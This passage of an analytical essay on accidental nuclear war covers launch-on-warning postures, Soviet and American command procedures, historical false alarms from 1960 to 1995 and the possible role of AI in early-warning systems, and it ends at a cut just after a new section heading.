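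Waltz was optimistic in 1981 partly because there were only two great powers. He believed that miscalculation was more likely in a world with several, because nobody could be sure who threatened whom, and he argued that small new arsenals would not create such a world. He thought no third state could compete with the United States and the Soviet Union, and he put Soviet output at about half the American level. China's output now exceeds half of America's, and China has a growing arsenal and a warning system. Waltz's theory therefore gives reason to worry about a third large arsenal, even if his reasons for welcoming a tenth small one may still hold.

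### What would change minds

Peaceful outcomes alone are unlikely to settle the dispute. Feaver, whom Knopf quotes, pointed out that a theory of deterrence that correctly predicted peace 99.5 per cent of the time would be a triumph of social science but would still leave a serious danger. If one in 200 crises between nuclear states ended in nuclear war, there would still be about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 100 crises without one. Ruling out a danger of that size with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 600 crises without a nuclear war, and there have been far fewer.

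How governments handle their weapons would be better evidence. Waltz and Seng expect a small state to hide its force and wait. Their argument would be weaker if newer nuclear states that could safely wait chose instead to keep assembled weapons on alert, bought sensors in order to fire on warning, or gave field commanders the ability to launch early in a crisis. A large conventional war between two nuclear states would count heavily against it, as would a single case of a leader ordering a launch because of a false report, even if someone stopped the launch.

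To change his mind, Sagan would need evidence that the newer organisations learn from their mistakes. Records might show that their officers reported mistakes without being punished, that commanders then changed procedures, and that the weapons stayed under control through several severe crises. The American records that support his theory became public only years, and in some cases decades, after the events. Until a newer nuclear state opens its archives, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has handled its weapons safely or covered up its mishaps.

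## The view that launch posture matters more than the number of arsenals

A third view of accidental war is that the danger comes mainly from readiness to launch before anyone has confirmed an attack, in any nuclear state, large or small. A government that retaliates only after nuclear explosions on its own soil cannot start a war because of a faulty radar. This view draws on both sides of the older debate, since Sagan worries most about assembled weapons on alert and Waltz required a deterrent that could survive without being fired early. If this view is right, the American and Russian arsenals account for most of the danger, and a tenth arsenal that keeps its warheads in storage adds little.

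A government that waits for a warhead to explode before retaliating will know that the attack was real and that the missile was not headed for another country, but it may not know who fired. Although it would have days instead of minutes to find out, each new arsenal would still add a suspect.

### From an alarm to a launch order in Moscow

In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs how Soviet leaders planned to respond to a warning. He relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because few documents are available.

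In the late 1960s, Soviet missile designers quarreled over strategy in a dispute nicknamed the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country keep its ICBMs in hardened silos, ride out an attack and then retaliate. Officials considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars were so close to the likely targets that they would have detected an attack late. Russia inherited this disadvantage. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, estimated that the United States would usually have confirmation from two kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and its second sensor might not confirm the attack until 10 to 17 minutes before.

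The Soviet procedure suited these conditions. It ran as follows:

1. The warning network raised an alarm and graded it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. Officers at the early-warning command centre, and perhaps at the air defence centre above it, checked the alarm and passed it to the General Staff. The network may have sent the gravest alarms up automatically, with the officers' assessment following.
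3. The General Staff's duty officer validated the alarm and set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. Podvig believes the call had to include the national leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. If they agreed to act, they used portable terminals called Cheget, the "nuclear briefcases", to send a preliminary command. This opened the channels through which a launch order could travel, but it launched nothing.
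5. The General Staff waited for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. The leaders could then order a launch, or decline to. They might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered as a probable accident.

Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent the preliminary command. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, adds that permission to use the weapons now requires codes from at least two of Russia's three terminals, whereas an American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

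Podvig concludes that the best-known Russian alarms, in 1983 and 1995, were less dangerous than popular accounts suggest, because under the standard procedure the leaders could have done no more than send a preliminary command. This is reassuring about a single alarm outside a crisis, but the command removes a physical barrier to launch. If a second alarm followed in the same crisis, only human judgement would be left to prevent a launch.

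Russian designers have also removed one human check. According to Ryabikhin, the plans for the satellite network included a channel for an operator to examine the sensor picture before a warning went out. The designers later dropped this channel, arguing that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. Operators can still object through a separate channel. In 1983 the sensor picture helped the duty officer recognise the alarm as false.

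### A backup for a dead leadership

Leaders who wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch may be killed by them, so Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter. It uses rockets that, in flight, broadcast the launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing command posts that an attack may have destroyed. A preliminary command would also authorise officers at a reserve command post to order a launch themselves, but only after they had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that they had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

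Barrett describes Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", as an automated system that can launch without real-time orders from national leaders. Podvig disputes that it is automated. Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode, which they would switch on in a dangerous period after telling the adversary. The idea did not get enough support from the leaders, and the system never operated that way. The commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but how much freedom its operators have is unknown. Ryabikhin repeats a report that artificial intelligence software runs it, but calls the report unconfirmed.

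Perimeter, the Russian system for retaliating if the country's leaders are killed, probably makes a launch on a false alarm less likely, because leaders who trust that someone will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. A radar fault could not meet the system's conditions, since they include actual explosions. A third country's bomb on Moscow might meet them if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command.

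In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing for launch under attack in the strict sense, which means launching after the first warheads explode but before the last. Engineers strengthened the missiles so that they could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Soviet forces could lose most of their missiles and still retaliate. In one document, planners assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

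### What Russia announces and what it may do

Russia's published doctrine suggests a quicker response. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against itself or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons. The text does not explicitly require that the attack be nuclear.

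Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian plans as the warning network improved. The National Security Archive, which reports his view, says President Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggest the same. Barrett notes that some Russian analysts favour the policy because they fear that too few missiles would survive an American first strike.

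Podvig answers that Moscow may have published the new wording to keep an attacker guessing, and that the reasons for waiting have not changed. He accepts that Russia can technically launch on warning and that adopting this practice would increase the danger from false alarms. But in his 2006 paper he wrote that the main purpose of the Russian warning system was almost certainly to allow a launch on warning in a crisis. The two accounts are consistent only if Russia has one practice for peacetime and another for a crisis. If so, officials in Moscow would strongly resist launching on an unexpected warning in peacetime but would resist much less if the same warning came during a crisis.

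### The American option to fire before impact

The United States keeps the option of launching its ICBMs before incoming warheads arrive. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) repeats that the country could retaliate credibly without using that option. President Biden's guidance told planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch during an attack. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), replacement guidance was coming in August 2026, so the wording may not last.

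Defenders of launch on warning have long valued it as a deterrent. Harold Brown, later defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of it made an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams make the same case about Putin's Russia in their War on the Rocks article *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They add that layers of safeguards have caught every past error and that the American arsenal has gone four decades without an accident.

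Critics of launch on warning include people who helped run the US nuclear forces. Blair, who practised launching on warning about a hundred times as a young missile officer, spent much of his later career arguing against it. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and three former heads of Strategic Command wanted to drop the option. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama criticised the high-alert posture, but neither changed it in office. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, warned that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

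One objection that Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raise in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* (2023) is that neither satellites nor radars can show whether a missile carries an armed warhead. Russia has test-fired unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also bases nuclear ones. If an unarmed missile were launched from there by accident, it could satisfy two-sensor confirmation without any nuclear weapon being in the air. An accidental launch is conceivable. In January 1984 a computer fault made an American Minuteman appear to be starting its own launch sequence, and security forces parked a truck on top of the silo, though the officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk.

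### How many missiles the option saves

Montoya and Kemp also calculated what the United States would lose by waiting. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silo-based missiles, running each 10,000 times. They pessimistically assumed that every Russian warhead reached its target and that no explosion disrupted the warheads behind it. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 American missiles survived. When Russia fired every ballistic missile it had deployed, about 102 survived.

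Launching on warning would therefore save between 195 and 298 missiles, each with one warhead. The United States also has about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles, so this protects roughly 14 to 21 per cent of the combined total. Russia would also use more warheads in the attack than it destroyed. The smallest version uses 400 warheads to destroy 195. The all-out version uses 1,386, and the extra 986 destroy only about 100 more missiles.

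Montoya and Kemp go further and argue that the United States would have little need for the lost missiles. They count 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. Assigning two warheads to each silo and four to each base takes 300 of the 400 American missiles, which leaves 100 for all other targets. An all-out Russian attack would empty the silos, leaving little reason to hit them, and the 102 surviving American missiles could cover the targets originally assigned to the 100.

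This works only if Russia fires everything. After the smallest attack, Russia would still have most of its missiles, and the 205 surviving American missiles could not cover all 138 sites under the same plan. Submarines could make up the difference, although Lowther and Williams expect Russia to first use conventional missiles against bombers and submarines in port. Even so, the United States would have hundreds of warheads left. The calculation is convincing evidence that retaliation does not depend on a quick launch, but it is weaker support for the claim that the United States would lose almost nothing by waiting.

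Montoya and Kemp also argue that the option of prompt launch makes retaliation more likely only when the alarm is false, since the United States would respond to a real attack anyway. Their argument depends on someone still being able to give the order after an attack. Chambers and colleagues, who advise against giving up prompt launch, think that losing contact between the president and the forces could create pressure to fire early, and they recommend making communications more likely to survive. They also concede that the United States would lose much less by riding out an attack on the silos now that each missile carries a single warhead. Better communications might therefore strengthen the case for waiting more than additional missiles would.

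### Taking missiles off alert

A president can promise to wait and then change his mind during an alarm. De-alerting physically prevents a launch within minutes, for instance by removing warheads from missiles. Lowther and Williams regard it as the only way to prove that the United States has given up prompt launch, but they think it would be a mistake because Russia could strike the silos, use satellites to see which had survived, and strike those again. If the missiles could fire back, Russia would have to destroy them all at once. This is a good argument against disabling the missiles, but a much weaker one against keeping them ready and waiting for the first explosions, because the surviving missiles could fire before the second wave arrived.

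A popular compromise in the 1990s and 2000s would have left each side with about 500 warheads on alert and let the other side verify that the rest were off alert. Podvig objected in 2006 that this would not remove the reason for launching on warning. He found that fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike on a likely 500-warhead force than on Russia's 2005 force. Putting more of the warheads on submarines at sea would have been safer, but the Russian military had already rejected such changes. The missiles still on alert could also be launched by mistake and start a war.

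He also objected to verification because it would let each government see the other putting its missiles back on alert in a crisis, and each would hurry to do the same. Nor does verification prevent accidents, since a disabled missile cannot fire whether or not a foreign inspector has seen it.

Podvig instead proposed secretly taking the whole force off alert most of the time and returning it to alert at intervals, so that an attacker could never be sure of finding the missiles disabled. He thought the change would mainly affect ICBMs, because bombers no longer stood on alert and submarines on patrol could be considered de-alerted. But Lowther and Williams describe submarine missiles as ready to launch at a moment's notice. The plan's weakness is its secrecy, because a rival would have to assume the missiles were on alert and would have no reason to relax. All the crews would also have to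 keep the secret, and Ryabikhin puts the number of Russian rocket officers on duty at almost 6,000.

Another proposal would change the launch order but not the missiles. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe a posture called "decide under attack", which they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. He could cancel it if the warning proved false, and the forces could still carry it out if he died. This resembles the Soviet preliminary command, except that the Soviet reserve post needed confirmed explosions before it could act. If an American strike went ahead unless the president cancelled it, a false alarm followed by a loss of communications could end in a launch. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy might fake an attack and then cut communications, and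 they rely on the delay and on backup channels to prevent disaster. Requiring a confirmed explosion before the order could take effect would be a stronger safeguard.

The United States is meanwhile investing in the silos that give it a reason to launch early. The Air Force may buy land for 120 new silos for its next ICBM, the Sentinel (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). In *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, Fetter (2026) returns to his 2019 argument that the country did not need a new ICBM.

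### Where the three views part

The reliability of warning systems matters to all three views, but in different ways. Sagan expects some combination of failures to get past the checks eventually, while Lowther and Williams take the record as proof that the checks work. Reliability would matter much less if no government would act on a warning alone. Podvig adds that better equipment can increase the risk, because people trust it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poor system produces a convincing false alarm every ten years and leaders act on one in 1,000 of them. A better system produces one every 50 years, but leaders act on one in 50. The better system is four times as likely to cause a war in any given year.

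New missile types could strain that trust. Falcone and colleagues warn that a machine-learning program trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Real launches are too rare to provide much training data, and operators who see the program correctly report "no attack" day after day may come to think it is more accurate than it is. In this case, an additional arsenal makes warning less reliable even for countries that have no quarrel with its owner.

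The hardest question for the posture view is whether a government can identify its attacker. A policy of waiting would remove most of the danger of accidental war if investigators could reliably trace a weapon after it exploded. Otherwise, new arsenals would add to the danger even if every government waited.

If the risk is proportional to the number of pairs of nuclear states, a tenth state would raise it by a quarter, because the number of pairs would rise from 36 to 45. If nearly all the risk comes from the two large forces on alert, a tenth state would barely change it, but a decision in Washington or Moscow to stop planning for prompt launch would greatly reduce it.

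Launch posture and the number of arsenals are separate issues only as long as new nuclear states keep their weapons off alert. China's move towards launch on warning suggests that they may not. If other states follow once they can afford early-warning sensors, concerns about numbers and posture will apply to the same countries.

Launch posture also affects how useful communication is. A government that intends to wait can spend an hour on the phone with a suspected attacker, but one that launches on warning has only a few minutes to both call and decide. Podvig doubts that sharing live sensor data would help in a crisis, because one side might detect an attack that the other's data did not show, and would then have to decide whether its rival was mistaken or lying.

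## How often warning systems have failed, and how close the failures came to a launch

In the first half of 1980, American officers held 2,228 conferences about signals from their missile warning system, or about twelve a day. All but 69 were routine and dealt with harmless signals or changes to the sensors. In the other 69, officers had to decide whether something they had detected might threaten North America. In 1979, they held 78 conferences of that kind and 1,544 routine ones. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published these counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

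Officers moved up to a threat assessment conference only four times in those eighteen months. Two concerned real objects: a falling rocket body that a radar in Oregon registered as a submarine-launched missile in October 1979, and a Soviet training launch in March 1980. The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from errors inside NORAD's computer system. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level at which the president joins.

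The counts leave out many equipment faults. NORAD officers guessed that a computer or communication line sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980. After repairs, GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that false events "have not stopped". No comparable Soviet count exists, though Podvig finds signs in Russian accounts that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity.

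### Moonrise and sunlight

The American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, entered service on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the rising Moon, which looked like a possible missile attack. A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from 3,000 miles away, roughly the radar's maximum range, returns in about a thirtieth of a second, while one from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, and a computer that matches the echo with a recent pulse will place the Moon far too close.

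Popular accounts of that night are dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD was at its maximum alert level. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the radar's signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, but notes that accounts disagree about whether the officers were calm or close to panic.

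A classified history written for the Pentagon in 1975 gives a much calmer account. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. The lack of impact points supports this account, because missiles heading for the United States would have had impact points to predict. Officers could not check the radar against another kind of sensor, because the first operational infrared satellite did not reach orbit until 1971. Engineers later changed how the radar filtered its echoes, and the Moon caused no more alarms.

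The Soviet satellite network, called Oko ("Eye"), had officially been in service for nine months when it raised its best-known false alarm, early on 26 September 1983. Its computers reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had the equipment and software checked, and his crew found nothing wrong. According to Podvig, the satellites' visual images did not confirm the launches. Chatham House, a London research institute, says poor weather prevented a visual check, in which case the absence of visible missiles would be much weaker evidence that the alarm was false.

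Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not attack out of the blue, and certainly not with five missiles from one base, and he knew the new satellites were unreliable. The alert's top reliability grade also made him suspicious, because he did not think the system could achieve it in those conditions. He later said he had put the odds at 50/50. Neither account mentions any forces moving. A commission reportedly concluded the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting, and the usual explanation is sunlight reflecting onto the infrared sensors.

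### Test data taken for an attack

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching on 9 November 1979. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Press reports had instead blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

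NORAD's computers automatically passed the simulated attack on to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Harold Brown, by then defense secretary, described what followed in a secret report for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command also received data directly from some sensors, and officers there noticed contradictions within a minute. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had found none.

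Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, five of them after the test data had stopped.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles were on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

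Brown's version deserves more weight, because he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, for a president who could check what he said. But he was also defending his own department and suggesting what to tell Congress and the press. Official accounts of the incident were also sometimes wrong. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but there had been no such alert.

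The most famous story about the 1979 alarm may actually be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, then the national security adviser. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to ring the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The 1979 alarm lasted only six or eight minutes, which is little time for three calls. The hour and the numbers are closer to those of the 1980 alarm, which began at about 2.25 a.m. with 200 missiles on one screen and then 2,020. Odom also listened in on that night's conference.

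NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. Brown assured Carter that the error could not happen again, because in future nobody would connect a test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data was mistaken for real data twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980 the computer at a new radar site processed a simulated missile as a real one. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position because of a mistaken instruction.

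Both times, officers called a missile display conference and recognised the error quickly, and no forces reacted. The organisers of the 6 March test had notified everyone involved three days in advance. The new rule helped people recognise test data when they appeared in the warning system, but it did not keep the data out. NORAD's separate test site finally opened that September.

### Screens that disagreed

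Between 28 May and 6 June 1980, a fault in NORAD's system caused three false alarms. NORAD sent a continuous stream of messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The device that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received reports of different attacks. NORAD's own screens, which got their data by another route, showed no attack, and its officers had no way to see what they were sending to the other posts.

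On 28 May the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at almost the same moment the Pentagon's alternate command centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody acted on either warning. The alarm of 3 June lasted 33 minutes. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from several official papers, including Brown's memo to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The papers disagree on some details, so the sequence below is approximate.

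| Time, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | The command's screen has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | The command's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
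| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, and soon the screen shows 220 ICBMs that have all landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
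| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had registered nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and the data differed from post to post. The alert still went on for nearly half an hour after they reached that conclusion. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the more senior conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous and sees no good reason for even the first conference.

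False signs of an attack appeared again on 6 June, after NORAD had restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft, although everyone already knew the system was showing missiles that did not exist. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false display, and the command kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes.

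Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. They were probably right, but NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and stray 2s do not explain a screen that showed 9,000 missiles. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing data. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and to the Air Force's attempt to adapt inadequate computers.

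### A research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995 a Black Brant XII research rocket took off from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km, in view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. The radar was working correctly. Norway had sent advance notice, but it probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm, and news of the launch reached at least one command centre in Moscow.

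Accounts conflict over what people in Moscow then believed, and for how long. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal, the Russian "nuclear briefcase", to talk to military leaders during the incident. If so, this false alarm reached a head of state, unlike any of the American ones.

Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and a message he received from Bruce Blair in 2014 contained evidence that somebody demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. News reports are also unreliable. Interfax reported that Russian defences had intercepted the missile, although Russia had no missile defences in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Even in the accounts that accept Yeltsin's claim, nobody sent the preliminary command that would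 have let a launch order through.

### Whether these were near misses

Chatham House argues that the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike for some time. Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He was an engineer who had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer. Blair, who knew him, thought he had not been trained to accept a computer's assessment as final. On this account, a more typical officer might have reported the warning as genuine.

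Podvig replies that the computers appear to have sent the warning automatically through the whole chain to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. He finds no evidence that the officers there were ready to believe an attack was under way or were considering a response. They were used to faults in the warning system, and he thinks they would probably have recognised this one without Petrov. Chatham House also accepts that Soviet forces did not plan to launch on warning.

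A lesser-known incident gives some idea of what other officers might have done. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. The staff of all but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. That supports Podvig, since most officers did not automatically obey the order. But one division did go on alert, so it mattered who was on duty. The comparison is also imperfect, because an alert order is less frightening than a report of missiles in the air.

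Petrov most likely cut short a dangerous alarm but did not single-handedly prevent a war. This conclusion is tentative because Podvig has so few Soviet documents to work from. The Soviet military evidently considered the alarm unusual, since it set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister.

American officials were similarly divided. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had judged the data correctly at every step. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". These judgements are compatible, since Brown was also confident that nobody would attack on false information. But he had lost faith in the computers and worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

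Senior officials away from the screens found the warnings harder to dismiss. When the Pentagon phoned Odom about the false submarine missile of October 1979, he wondered how to use his "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). By Gates's account, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. Unlike the duty officers, Brzezinski could not see that the sensors were quiet. He had only a missile count given to him over the telephone, and a president would be in much the same position.

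The other side could also react to a false alarm. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who detected American alert measures might raise their own alert. A US defense official could not rule it out and replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Bracken worries that such reactions could spread from one nuclear state to another.

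### What survival can show

None of these alarms led to a launch. Duty officers repeatedly recognised false alarms caused by several kinds of fault, usually within minutes, which is good evidence that they can do so in peacetime. It is much weaker evidence about presidents, who were never on the calls. A false alarm would reach a missile attack conference only if the earlier stages had failed, and nothing in the American record up to 1980 shows how well that last stage would work.

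A long run without disaster also does not mean that the danger was tiny. If the chance of a launch on a false alarm had been 1 per cent a year ever since the Thule radar entered service, the chance of getting through the 66 years to 2026 without such a launch would still have been about 52 per cent. A constant risk would have to exceed roughly 4.5 per cent a year for the chance of so long a run to fall below one in twenty. Selection also biases the historical record toward survival, because few people would be left to write histories of false alarms if one had ended in a large nuclear war.

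The circumstances may also have made these false alarms easier to dismiss. Scott Sagan, as summarised by the Archive, argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis with Moscow. Officers would then have had a real signal on their sensors to match the false one on their screens, or a reason to expect an attack. Podvig agrees that context mattered a great deal on the Soviet side. Officers there expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss a sudden attack as implausible, but they could not have reasoned that way during a war. Petrov still dismissed the warning in the tense autumn of 1983, but that is only one case, and it did not happen during a war.

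Several serious false alarms involved new equipment. The Thule radar was five days old when it mistook the Moon for missiles, and Oko had been in service for nine months when it gave its false alarm in September 1983. NORAD brought its new computer system into operation in 1979, the year of its worst false alarm. Wright predicted in 2015 that China would discover its own surprises as it built a warning system. American and Soviet experience cannot spare China these surprises, because nobody at Thule foresaw the problem with the Moon, and that error could not have taught NORAD about the test software behind the 1979 alarm. A new warning network is therefore probably most dangerous in its early years, when its operators have the least experience, although operators who know the equipment is new may also trust it less.

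The known incidents are a minimum. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012. Another memo from that summer, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), came out only in January 2025, and censors still withhold its instructions on what commands should do after a missile warning.

### What artificial intelligence might change

Antony Blinken, as US secretary of state, said that artificial intelligence (AI) should not be "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks the issue is more complicated, because the people who decide will rely on information that computers have already processed. AI could therefore influence a launch decision even if only people make it.

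The most obvious use for AI in early warning is to sort harmless signals from dangerous ones. Hart and Goldwater describe how hard it is to make satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without sending officers too many irrelevant detections. A program that recognised sunlight, fires and familiar rocket launches could spare officers many of their twelve conferences a day and leave them more time for doubtful cases.

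Better sorting of sensor data would have helped with some of the famous alarms more than others. It might have recognized the Moon in 1960 and the sunlight in 1983, provided that its designers had thought of them or had examples to train it on. In 1995 the radar's detection was correct, but the operators lacked Norway's notice. In 1979 and 1980 the errors entered the system downstream of the sensors, so better sorting would have made no difference. A simple check, without AI, that the numbers on the screen matched the sensor data would have exposed those errors.

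Testing such a program would be even harder than finding the data to train it. A program that answered "no attack" at all 3,850 missile display conferences of 1979 and the first half of 1980 would have had a perfect score. Designers would have to use simulated attacks to test whether a program could recognise a real one, and a simulation contains only what people thought to put in it. Chatham House raises the related problem that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. Petrov knew that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. A programmer could write that rule into the software, but not a rule for every absurdity a human might notice.

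AI could also make errors harder to catch. When the Strategic Air Command's staff doubted their screen on 3 June 1980, they could call NORAD, whose officers could check the sensors and report that nothing was there. Podvig asks what would happen if the screen instead showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt if the officers there did not know how the program had reached its conclusion.

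The usual safeguard is to keep a human in charge, but the 1980 alarms show that this can achieve little by itself. The people in charge had sensor data that contradicted the screen, and they believed NORAD when it told them within three minutes that there was no attack. They still sent crews to the bombers, called two conferences and launched an aircraft, because their procedures required it when the screen showed many missiles. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if their checklist had included the option of saying that they did not trust the machine. Chatham House similarly recommends that commanders encourage duty officers to question their systems. Both proposals would somewhat slow the response to a real attack, so a force that plans to launch on warning has the most reason to resist them.

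After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. He could do this because the two arrived separately. If an AI program combined all the sensor data into a single assessment and officers saw nothing else, they would have no way to make that comparison.

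## Whether a single launch can be traced to the right country in time

When American officers saw hundreds of missiles on their screens in 1979 and 1980, they hardly had to ask who had fired them, because only the Soviet Union could have launched so many at the United States. Their main question was whether the attack was real. A single missile is harder to attribute, because several countries might have fired it.

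### How analysts put a name to a missile

Analysts start with the launch point, which infrared satellites can locate directly. If only a radar detects the missile, computers can trace its path backwards, but the estimate is less exact because the radar usually misses the powered part of the flight, when the missile is still steering.

The flight also gives clues to the type of missile. Types differ in how long their engines burn, how bright the exhaust is and when the stages separate, so analysts can compare a launch with recordings of earlier tests. They then ask which countries had such a missile in that place, using what they know about bases and submarine patrols. Finally, they consider politics, including who had a quarrel with the target or had been making threats.

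When a missile is launched from land, the launch location is almost enough to identify whose missile it is, because governments control their own territory. But the location does not show whether the government ordered the launch. If a missile left a Russian silo by accident, the target country could correctly trace it to Russia and still mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

### The argument over a film

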